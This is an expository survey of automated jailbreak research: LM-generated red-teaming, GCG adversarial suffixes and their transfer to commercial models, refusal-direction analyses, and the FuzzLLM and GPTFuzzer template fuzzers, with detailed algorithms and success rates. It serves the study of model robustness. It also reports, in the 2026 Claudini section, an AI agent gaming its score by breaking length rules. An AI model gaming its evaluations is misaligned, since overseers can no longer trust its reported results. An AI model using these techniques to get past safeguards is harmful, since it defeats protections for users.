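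Gradient searches tend to produce strings that no ordinary user would type. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) wanted instead to find failures that users might meet. (Red teaming means testing a system by playing its adversary.) They had one language model write questions, passed them to a chatbot and used a classifier to score the replies. This method does not require gradients from the chatbot.

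Both the question writer and the chatbot were Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion weights. The chatbot version had a handwritten introduction that set up a conversation. To score replies, Perez and colleagues trained a smaller Gopher, with 1.4 billion weights, on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. For any question x and reply y it returns r(x, y), the probability that the reply is offensive. They generated questions in four ways:

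- **Zero-shot generation.** The model continues a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Perez and colleagues sampled half a million different questions like this.
- **Stochastic few-shot generation.** The list now starts with five of those questions, drawn with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where T = 0.1. A question whose reply scored 0.9 is about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one whose reply scored 0.1.
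- **Supervised learning.** They trained the question writer further on the questions that had drawn offensive replies.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from that trained version, they rewarded the writer with −log(1 − r), which grows as the classifier becomes surer that a reply is offensive. A penalty of strength α discouraged it from drifting too far from its starting point.

The half-million zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The other methods raised the rate, but their questions were less varied. The table reports Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between questions from the same method. A higher score means more repetitive questions.

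| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

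With the weakest penalty, the question-writing model mostly repeated one theme. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, most of which asked in some form what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. For a developer who wants to know how a chatbot fails, the 18,444 varied failures are probably more useful than a 42% success rate on one theme. More impressively, at α = 0.4 the model's questions were about as effective and varied as those of the paid adversaries, and far fewer of them were themselves offensive.

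All these percentages depend on the classifier. Perez and colleagues warn that such classifiers are often inaccurate or biased, and in the reinforcement learning runs the same classifier supplied both the reward and the final score. The few-shot method feeds high-scoring questions back into its prompt, so either search can drift towards cases the classifier gets wrong, as a fuzzer can when its check for failures is unreliable.

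Exact rules could detect some other failures. A search for 13 consecutive words from the training data found 1,709 replies that repeated it, and in 821 of them the passage occurred only once in the training set. The writer then produced 100,000 questions about phone numbers. The chatbot gave a number in 3,206 replies, and 479 of the distinct numbers came from the training data. Some belonged to private individuals or hospitals, and the chatbot presented a few as its own. These rules were simple to apply, but they could find only the kinds of failure that someone had specified in advance.

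Perez and colleagues also let the two models converse for up to 16 turns. When the researchers gave the question writer provocative prompts or examples, the chatbot's replies tended to become more offensive as the conversation went on. A reply was more likely to be offensive when more of the chatbot's earlier replies had been. *No Offense Taken* (2023) applied the four ways of generating questions to much smaller models, with a version of GPT-2 as the writer. Most of the questions in both projects were ordinary ones that a chatbot should have been able to answer politely, rather than requests it should have refused.

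## Gradient search reaches chat models, June and July 2023

By the spring of 2023, researchers could use gradients to find strings that made GPT-2 produce chosen kinds of text. Chat models trained to refuse were the next target, but the first systematic attempt on one failed. In June, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested two existing attacks on three models: GPT-2; Meta's LLaMA, which had no safety training; and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that had learned to refuse many harmful requests by being fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT.

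### A failed attack and a test of the attack

The two attacks were GBDA and ARCA. Jones and colleagues had designed ARCA earlier that year to find a prompt that makes a language model output a given string. Like HotFlip and AutoPrompt, ARCA swaps tokens one position at a time. HotFlip and AutoPrompt compute the gradient only at the token now in the position, while ARCA also computes it at several possible replacements, which gives a more reliable shortlist of tokens to try.

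Carlini and colleagues took the opening of an ordinary conversation and let each attack add as many as 30 tokens to the user's side. Each attack tried to make the model output a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Chat software inserts a marker between the user's message and the model's reply that the attacker can't change. This made the task harder than the one ARCA was designed for, in which the attacker controls the text right up to the output. The table shows success rates with the added tokens placed before or after the user's question.

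| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The success rate on Vicuna never exceeded 8%, even though the judge counted any response that contained the toxic phrase, including one in which Vicuna swore and then said it was joking. When the added tokens came before the question, the attacks succeeded just as rarely on LLaMA, which did not have Vicuna's training, so in that position at least, something other than the training was making them fail.

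To test whether the attacks were too weak, Carlini and colleagues tried them on problems known to have a solution. They took Wikipedia snippets that GPT-2 almost always continues with the same token, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". They put token sequences in front of each snippet, either every possible sequence or a random million, and recorded what GPT-2 produced. Occasionally the continuation changed. For example, if the text before "Barack" is "The first name [", GPT-2 will probably close the bracket instead. The researchers then chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million and tested whether each attack could find a sequence that produced them.

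Brute force had already solved every one of these problems. Given the same number of tokens, ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Given ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%. Either attack can therefore fail when a solution exists, so its failure is no evidence that a model is safe. The targets were harmless, and the model was GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute, so the test doesn't prove that Vicuna had a jailbreak to find.

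Carlini and colleagues found better evidence that chat models could be made to produce harmful output when they attacked models that accept images, some of them built on Vicuna. These systems convert a picture into embeddings and pass them to the language model. The researchers altered the pictures by gradient descent and got the toxic output they wanted in every case. Some embeddings could therefore cause toxic output, but it was still unknown whether any sequence of real tokens could do the same. They conjectured that a better search would find one.

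### What GCG optimises

The better search appeared the following month, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Carlini and Nasr were co-authors. GCG leaves the user's request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, which it changes one token at a time.

A search needs a number to minimise, so Zou and colleagues needed a measurable stand-in for compliance. They chose one that people who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew about. Their search looks for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing and restating the request. Suppose a model trained to keep the endings of detective novels secret receives the request "Name the murderer". The target might be "Sure, here is the name of the murderer", since the natural continuation of that opening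 is the name.

Zou and colleagues considered two alternatives. The search could aim for a complete answer, but a request usually has many acceptable answers, and a suffix that produces one of them would be no use for other requests. It could also aim for the word "Sure" alone, but then it might settle on a suffix that tells the model to forget the question and tell a joke, and the model would say "Sure" without answering. Restating the request after "Sure" addresses this problem by tying the opening to the question.

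For a target opening with tokens y_1 to y_H and a suffix s, the loss is

L(s) = −Σ_i log p(y_i | request, s, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

where the model also receives the usual markup around the conversation. Imagine a target of only three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.001, 0.6 and 0.9. The loss is −log(0.001 × 0.6 × 0.9), or 7.5, and the first token accounts for 6.9 of that. If a suffix raises the first probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.3. In this example, nearly all the work lies in getting the model past the point where it would otherwise begin a refusal.

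The loss is still only a proxy for compliance. A model can begin with the target words and then refuse, or it can comply using different words while the loss stays high.

### How GCG searches

In the main experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and the search ran for 500 steps:

1. Put 20 arbitrary tokens after the request.
2. Compute the gradient and use HotFlip's estimate to shortlist the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 positions. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
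3. Draw 512 of those swaps at random.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes and compute its exact loss.
5. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and return to step 2.

The exact checks dominate the cost, at about 256,000 runs of the model for a full attack.

The film-review classifier can illustrate a single step of GCG. To get the label "positive", an attacker would leave "The film is slow" unchanged and append two words, such as "table north". Suppose the draw in step 3 includes these three swaps.

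| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Exact change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| "table" becomes "harbour" | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| "north" becomes "velvet" | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| "north" becomes "seven" | −0.2 | −0.15 |

The estimate favours "harbour", but the exact loss falls most with "velvet", so GCG makes that swap.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in where it runs its exact checks at each step. AutoPrompt runs them all at one position, while GCG spreads them over every position. If AutoPrompt had picked the first word of this suffix, it would have tested "harbour" but not "velvet". Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor, and both methods run the model the same number of times per step.

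To make a suffix universal, GCG adds up the losses for several requests. To help it transfer, GCG also adds up the losses for several models:

total loss = Σ_models Σ_requests L(s)

GCG adds up the losses across requests, so a swap that lowers the loss by 0.6 for one request but raises it by 0.5 for another scores only −0.1, and loses to a swap that lowers both by 0.3. GCG limits the size of each gradient before adding them, so that no single request dominates the shortlist of swaps. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than optimising for all the requests from the start. When GCG uses several models, they must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because otherwise their gradients refer to different vocabularies and GCG can't simply add them.

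### AdvBench and the results on open models

Zou and colleagues wrote their own benchmark, AdvBench, because no suitable one existed. It has two parts, each with 500 items. The first consists of harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string exactly. The second consists of harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. Many later papers reused the requests, although they are less varied than one would expect of a set of 500. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, point out that 25 of them mention bombs.

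Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ in attacks on Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained chat model. PEZ adjusts embeddings by gradient descent, but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens and replaces the embeddings with real tokens at the end. In the table, "one request" means the search optimised a separate suffix for each request. "New requests" means it optimised one suffix on 25 requests, and the researchers then tried that suffix on 100 others.

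| Model and task | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, exact string | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna, one request | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| Vicuna, new requests | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-2, exact string | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2, one request | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama-2, new requests | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

The June conjecture was right, and confirming it didn't require GCG. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, jailbroke Vicuna almost every time when given an affirmative opening as its target. GCG did better than AutoPrompt on the harder tasks of forcing an exact string and attacking Llama-2. The two methods that search over continuous values did badly on every task.

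On Llama-2, a suffix optimised for 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones, but suffixes optimised for a single request worked on only 56% of the requests they were made for. This is surprising because extra requests should make the search harder. They may have stopped it from settling on strings that only just fit one target. However, the 84% comes from a single suffix, and results vary a good deal from run to run. Three suffixes that Meade and colleagues optimised on the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful responses by an average of only 4 percentage points.

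### Transfer to commercial models

The suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues had never seen, and this result drew the most attention. They optimised two suffixes on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-weight versions of Vicuna, using 25 requests, and a third on both Vicunas and two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. They then tested the suffixes with 388 new requests on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

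| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
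| Any of these four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People usually quote the figures in the last row, which count a success if any of four suffixes works. No single suffix did as well. The attack also had more chances to succeed against PaLM-2. Its responses were random, so the researchers drew eight for each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude models, they used settings meant to give the same response every time.

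The paper also reports inconsistent success rates for two of the models. Its text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while its introduction gives "up to 84%" for the pair. The difference matters most for GPT-4, because the paper claims that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and the figure in the text supports that claim but the one in the table does not. The table's figures are safer to use because the paper specifies which suffixes and requests produced them.

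Longer suffixes and longer searches didn't always help. GPT-4 often failed to parse the three joined suffixes and replied with requests for clarification. In the run with four models, transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of the search. It then declined while the loss on the open models continued to fall slightly, because the search had begun to overfit to those models.

One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack on GPT-3.5 had failed, and got nearly all of them to work.

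Zou and colleagues had shown preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and they expected their published examples to stop working.

### Why suffixes transfer

Zou and colleagues suggested that the success rate was high on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's responses, which made it roughly a distilled copy, a model trained to imitate another. Researchers who attack image classifiers have long known that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated models. If so, Claude 2 may have looked robust mainly because nobody had attacked a copy of it.

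Their own table supports this explanation only in part. GPT-3.5 has the highest rate in the last row. But the better Vicuna suffix worked no more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, and barely more often than on PaLM-2, a Google model with no such link to Vicuna. PaLM-2's rate is somewhat inflated, however, because it was given eight attempts. Adding Guanaco to the search also raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, which the explanation gives no reason to expect.

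The paper proposes a proper test, which is to make copies of other commercial models and attack those. A graph in the same paper shows the results of a similar test, in which suffixes optimised on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than suffixes from the other models tried. But these results are averaged over a set of commercial models. If copying fully explained the transfer, the gain should be concentrated on Claude, and an average can't show whether it was.

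Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a cleaner experiment in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They trained one developer's model, the "student", on the responses that another developer's model, the "teacher", gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, so that it would continue to refuse them, but none of the teacher's responses to such requests. They then used GCG to optimise suffixes on the student and tried them on the teacher. In all three pairs of models, suffixes optimised on the trained student transferred better than suffixes optimised on the same student before training.

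So imitation does increase transfer, even when the imitator learns nothing about the teacher's refusals. Angell and colleagues think that the training makes the two models represent text more similarly. To measure this, they gave both models 10,000 ordinary prompts and, for each prompt, listed the 100 others whose activations were closest to it. If G and G′ are the two models' complete sets of such neighbour pairs,

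similarity = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

In the largest pair, this rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with training. Across 20 open models and more than 10,000 jailbreak prompts of many kinds, transfer was never poor between highly similar models. It was also good between some dissimilar models, so similarity appears sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity fits the 2023 results better as an explanation than copying alone. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT output probably helped attacks developed on it transfer to GPT-3.5, but models trained on much the same internet text may resemble each other enough for some transfer without any copying.

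Transfer also depends on how robust the target is, not just on its similarity to the source models. Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 procedure, with three suffixes for each combination of source models, and tested the results on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes raised the rate of harmful responses, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard. Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco and to another chat model, MPT-7B-Chat. The average increase was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β. Suffixes didn't reliably transfer even between the two sizes of Llama-2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4, though OpenAI may have patched both models by then.

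Developers had trained all the resistant models on people's or models' preferences between responses, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. GCG easily broke models that had only learned to imitate examples of good responses. Meade and colleagues made one such model by training the base version of Llama-2 on the responses of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the copy gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of requests, almost as few as the original. But GCG found suffixes that worked on the copy in only a few steps, while the original was slow and difficult to attack.

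This limits what an attack on a copy can achieve. A suffix may exploit a weakness that the copy doesn't share with its teacher, however similar the two are otherwise. When Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) published their paper in a journal, they described transfer as poor and inconsistent and dropped "universal" from the title, where it had meant that a suffix works on every model. Their experiments confirmed the other sense of "universal", that one suffix works for many requests. Suffixes that broke the imitation-trained models generally also worked on new requests, including ones on quite different subjects.

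### What a suffix does inside the model

Several researchers looked for the cause in the models' activations. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) examined triggers for GPT-2 and found that their internal representations lie close to those of the text they were optimized to produce, so gibberish may resemble a meaningful prompt to the model. The paper left transfer between models as an open problem.

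Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, approached it with far more data. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, for each of four open models, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. Their analysis relies on the refusal direction, a discovery by other researchers. To find it, they average a model's activations over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

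v = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. If a is the activation for a request alone and a_s the activation for the same request with suffix s, the suffix's "push" is

push = a · v − a_s · v

For example, if a request scores 6 along the refusal direction by itself and 2 with the suffix, the push is 4.

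Suffixes that pushed strongly away from the refusal direction worked on more requests, and suffixes in general worked more often on requests that scored low on that direction to begin with. In the statistical models that Ball and colleagues fitted, the resemblance between a new request and the one the suffix was made for explained at most 5% of the variation in success, while the identity of the request and the suffix explained most of it. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. These findings help explain why one suffix can work on many requests, since it has the same refusal mechanism to overcome each time.

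Transfer between models was less even. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did on Llama. A difference in robustness can explain this gap, which a symmetrical measure of similarity cannot.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds that attacks made in text can transfer between models, while attacks made directly on internal activations don't. This is plausible because two models can have similar refusal mechanisms but represent them with different activation values. Each model converts a text suffix into its own activations, but an activation copied from another model skips that step.

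Other studies also found that a suffix often works on requests it was not optimized for. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes on a small Gemma model from Google, each for a single request. Most worked on at least 2% of the other requests, which is a low threshold, and their strength varied widely. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that suffixes with a high final loss, which GCG would treat as failures, worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for suffixes with a low loss. Even suffixes from searches of only ten steps transferred to other requests 30% of the time on one model. These results resemble the decline in transfer that Zou and colleagues saw late in their search. A low loss means that a suffix is good at producing one particular opening, which can come at the expense of a more general effect on refusal. *AnchorRep*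 attributes all of this to insufficient safety training, which agrees with the robustness that Meade and colleagues found in preference-trained models.

### GCG on newer models

Later tests found much lower success on some newer models, but most of those tests also searched less thoroughly. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, attacked three open models and judged the responses in two ways. One method counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". The other used GPT-4o to judge whether the response was harmful.

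| Model | AdvBench, no refusal phrase | AdvBench, GPT-4o | Coding requests, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not reported | 4.0% | 12.3% |

The phrase check produced rates about 30 percentage points higher on both of the smaller models. It was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because that reasoning rarely contains the stock phrases. Tan and colleagues also tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse suffix to escape dead ends. The variant improved the rate measured by the phrase check but made no clear difference to the rate measured by GPT-4o.

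They conclude that larger models are harder to attack. Their data support this only weakly, because the three models come from different developers and differ in far more than size. The 4.0% figure also came from a small search of 200 steps with 100 exact checks each, about a thirteenth of the model runs that Zou and colleagues used.

Comparing models within one family is more informative. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) describes a continuous version of GCG that runs about 33 times faster than the original and did better on Llama-2-7B-Chat. On Google's Gemma models, its success fell as the models grew and was negligible at 12 billion weights, so the researchers didn't test the 27-billion version. But they tried only one suffix per configuration and counted any response without refusal phrases as a success. The smallest Gemma became incoherent, and this scoring method can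 count incoherent responses as compliance.

The control test of June 2023 showed that an attack can fail because it is too weak, which may explain any of these low rates. By 2026 there was direct evidence that plain GCG was far from the strongest search available. More than 30 published methods descend from it or pursue the same goal. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), for example, changes only where the tokens go, comparing placement before the request with placement after it. *Claudini* (2026) ran 33 of the existing methods with equal amounts of computation, then had AI agents, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, use the methods' code and results to develop better ones.

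The agents' new methods outperformed existing ones in two tests. The first test used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe so that developers can filter them. On 40 harmful requests that the agents hadn't seen, the best existing method got 47.5% past the filter, while the best new methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. The second test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. The new methods succeeded every time against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist such attacks, compared with 82% for the best existing method after extensive tuning. The agents had developed these methods on unrelated smaller models, using random strings as targets.

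The first figure measures how often the attack gets a fixed verdict from the filter. This differs from the usual jailbreak rate because a chat model behind the filter might still refuse. Most of the agents' improvement came from combining parts of published methods and tuning their settings, which suggests that those methods had been performing well below their potential. Late in one run, the agent began to game its score, for instance by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed. The measured loss fell sharply, but the gain didn't carry over to new requests.

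All these methods need the target model's weights. An attacker who lacks them, as with a commercial service, must either hope that prompts optimized on another model transfer to the target or use a search that works without gradients.

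## Fuzzers built to find jailbreaks, September to November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, three groups built fuzzers that need access only to a model's responses. FuzzLLM combines known kinds of jailbreak. GPTFuzzer rewrites whole templates and keeps the rewrites that work. JADE makes the grammar of the question more complex and uses no templates.

### FuzzLLM: combining known kinds of jailbreak

*FuzzLLM* (2023) sorts handwritten jailbreaks into three classes. Role play puts the request inside a story or a conversation between characters. Output constraint restricts the form of the response to draw the model's attention away from the content. Privilege escalation presses the model to drop its restrictions outright. Each class has a template with one slot for the question and another for a detail typical of the class, which the fuzzer takes from a list. The researchers also combined templates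 so that two or three classes share one question. Including the three single classes, this gives seven combinations.

ChatGPT rewords the templates, and the fuzzer fills the slots with details and questions. The 24 questions cover eight subjects that OpenAI's policies prohibit. For each of the seven combinations, the researchers drew 300 prompts at random and sent them to eight models. Vicuna-13B judged the responses. In a manual check, it mislabelled 4% of responses, compared with 12% and 14% for two other open models. The table gives success rates for five of the eight models tested.

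| Class of jailbreak | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA-7B | LongChat-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 70.0% | 26.3% | 93.7% | 16.7% | 5.5% |
| Output constraint | 53.0% | 57.4% | 59.4% | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 63.7% | 30.3% | 55.0% | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Role play + output | 80.0% | 79.7% | 80.7% | 50.0% | 38.3% |
| Role play + privilege | 87.7% | 42.7% | 79.0% | 22.7% | 13.4% |
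| Privilege + output | 83.3% | 45.7% | 64.0% | 21.3% | 9.1% |
| All three | 89.7% | 80.1% | 76.7% | 26.3% | 17.7% |
| All prompts | 75.3% | 51.7% | 68.5% | 23.6% | 13.5% |

Combining classes usually raised the success rate, and on the OpenAI models one combination accounted for a little under half of the average gain over single classes. Role play with an output constraint succeeded 38.3% of the time on GPT-4, but adding privilege escalation lowered the rate to 17.7%. Perhaps OpenAI had trained its models to recognise open demands to break the rules, so adding privilege escalation made the prompt easier to detect.

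The researchers also compared FuzzLLM with simply rewording existing jailbreaks, which succeeded 23.1% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 11.9% on GPT-4. FuzzLLM's four combined classes averaged 30.1% and 19.6%. Without the class that combines role play and output constraint, the averages fall to 23.4% and 13.4%, hardly better than rewording.

The attack succeeded less often on LLaMA than on Vicuna, even though LLaMA had no safety training to make it refuse and Vicuna does refuse many requests. LLaMA probably failed to follow many of the prompts. The success rate therefore depends on how well a model follows elaborate instructions as well as on how readily it refuses.

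When the researchers cut Vicuna's responses off after 64 tokens, the measured success rate rose from about 75% to 82% because of a fault in the judge. Vicuna tends to repeat a question before answering it, and the judge counted responses that contained only the repeated question as violations.

FuzzLLM does not use its results to decide what to try next, so it is closer to Miller's streams of random characters than to AFL. Its inputs are much better structured than Miller's, though. It is most useful for surveying which kinds of jailbreak a model is vulnerable to.

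### GPTFuzzer: rewriting whole templates

GPTFuzzer does learn from its results. Yu and colleagues modelled it on AFL and gave it 77 templates that people had written and shared online. They left out templates that were tied to one particular question, and condensed those that needed several turns of conversation into a single message. The program then runs this loop:

1. Choose a template from the pool.
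2. Pick one of five mutation operators and have a language model apply it.
3. Insert the question, or each question from a set, into the new template and send the result to the target.
4. Have the judge label every response.
5. If any response counts as a jailbreak, add the new template to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 1 until the query budget runs out.

The harmless book-club template from earlier can illustrate the operators. Crossover needs a second parent, such as "A quiz host reads out the next card: [QUESTION]".

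| Operator | What the language model does | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes a template in the same style with new content | "A chess society has posted this puzzle: [QUESTION]" |
| Crossover | Blends two templates | "A book club has hired a quiz host, who reads out its query: [QUESTION]" |
| Expand | Adds sentences at the beginning | "Rain is falling on the library. A book club has sent in the following query: [QUESTION]" |
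| Shorten | Condenses long sentences | "A book club asks: [QUESTION]" |
| Rephrase | Rewords every sentence but keeps the meaning | "The following query has come in from a book club: [QUESTION]" |

ChatGPT rewrote the templates, with random sampling on so that the same operator could produce many different versions of one template. Yu and colleagues graded a sample of its rewrites from 0 to 3 for how well they followed the instruction. The average was 2.73 for Shorten but only 1.63 for Crossover. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on most operators but took almost three times as long. The researchers also tried an operator that inserts text into the middle of a template, but only GPT-4 could do this reliably, so Expand adds text at the beginning instead.

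### How GPTFuzzer chooses the next seed

Some templates are far more effective than others, so a fuzzer wastes attempts if it treats them all alike. But if it always returns to the best one so far, it may never discover a better one. A standard compromise is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which gives every seed a score and picks the highest:

score = r + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the average reward from past uses of the seed, n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen it, N is the number of rounds so far, and c is a constant. When the fuzzer tests each template on a set of questions, the reward is the share of questions on which the template succeeds. The second term is large for seeds the fuzzer has rarely tried.

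Yu and colleagues don't state their value of c. A later re-implementation, PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.attacks.gptfuzzer_attack.fuzzer.selection*, sets c to 1 for plain UCB and to 0.5 for the tree search described below, which uses nearly the same score. With c at 0.5, three seeds might score as follows after 20 rounds.

| Seed | Average reward r | Times chosen n | Second term | Score |
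|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 14 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The fuzzer picks B. Seed A has the higher average, but the fuzzer has tried B only four times, so B's average may be too low. If the next rewrite of B fails completely, B's average falls to 0.32 and its score to 0.82, and the fuzzer goes back to A.

UCB can still choose most of its templates from one family of similar ones. To counter this, Yu and colleagues arranged the templates in a tree, as some software fuzzers already did with their inputs. For example, *AlphaFuzz* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) treated the choice of seed as a planning problem and used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go.

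In GPTFuzzer's tree, the human-written templates form the top level, and each successful rewrite becomes a child of the template it came from. To choose a seed, the program starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a template without children. After testing a rewrite of that seed, it credits the reward to every template along the path.

Ordinary tree search has two drawbacks for this purpose. It selects only templates without children, so a good template drops out of use as soon as it has produced one successful rewrite. It can also follow a single lineage deeper and deeper, making rewrites of rewrites of the same original. Yu and colleagues' version, MCTS-Explore, deals with the first problem by stopping early with probability p at each level and using the template it has reached. To discourage long lineages, it reduces any positive reward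 according to the length of the path:

adjusted reward = max(reward − α × path length, β)

Yu and colleagues later gave the settings as p = 0.1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2. If a new template succeeds on 70% of the questions and the path has length 3, the adjusted reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a path of length 6, the subtraction would leave 0.1, so the reward is raised to the minimum, β = 0.2.

Because of the minimum, a template that works on only one question in 100 earns 0.2, as much as a template that works on 40 of them at the end of a path of length 2. PandaGuard instead multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks as the lineage grows, so a template that rarely works earns little. Two implementations of GPTFuzzer can therefore search in noticeably different ways.

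### Training a judge

The loop needs a judge that is fast, cheap to run and usually right. Yu and colleagues first defined four kinds of response. In a full refusal, the model declines. In a partial refusal, it plays the role the template assigns but withholds the forbidden content. In partial compliance, it gives the content with a warning, and in full compliance, it gives it without one. They counted both kinds of compliance as jailbreaks.

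They then put 100 questions into each of the 77 human-written templates, collected ChatGPT's 7,700 responses and labelled them all by hand. They used 80% of the labelled responses to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to make the same judgements, and the other 1,540 to compare it with four alternatives.

| Judge | Accuracy | Jailbreaks it recognised | Refusals it took for jailbreaks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
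| Matching refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 s |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| Trained RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

The first two judges are worse than their accuracy suggests. Calculating from the table, only about 35% of the responses were jailbreaks, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have been right about 65% of the time. The moderation service checks for overtly toxic language, so it may miss a jailbreak that lists instructions in neutral language.

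Phrase matching did badly because its list included words as broad as "illegal" and "unethical", so a response that answered the question and added a warning would count as a refusal. In Tan and colleagues' later tests of GCG, phrase matching made the opposite error, counting refusals as answers. Which error is more common depends on the list and on how the model words its refusals.

RoBERTa did outperform the other methods, but the test favored it. Yu and colleagues used different questions in the training and test data, but the same templates appeared in both, and every response came from ChatGPT. During fuzzing, RoBERTa had to classify Llama-2's responses to newly written templates, and nobody had measured its accuracy on those.

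### Results on Llama-2

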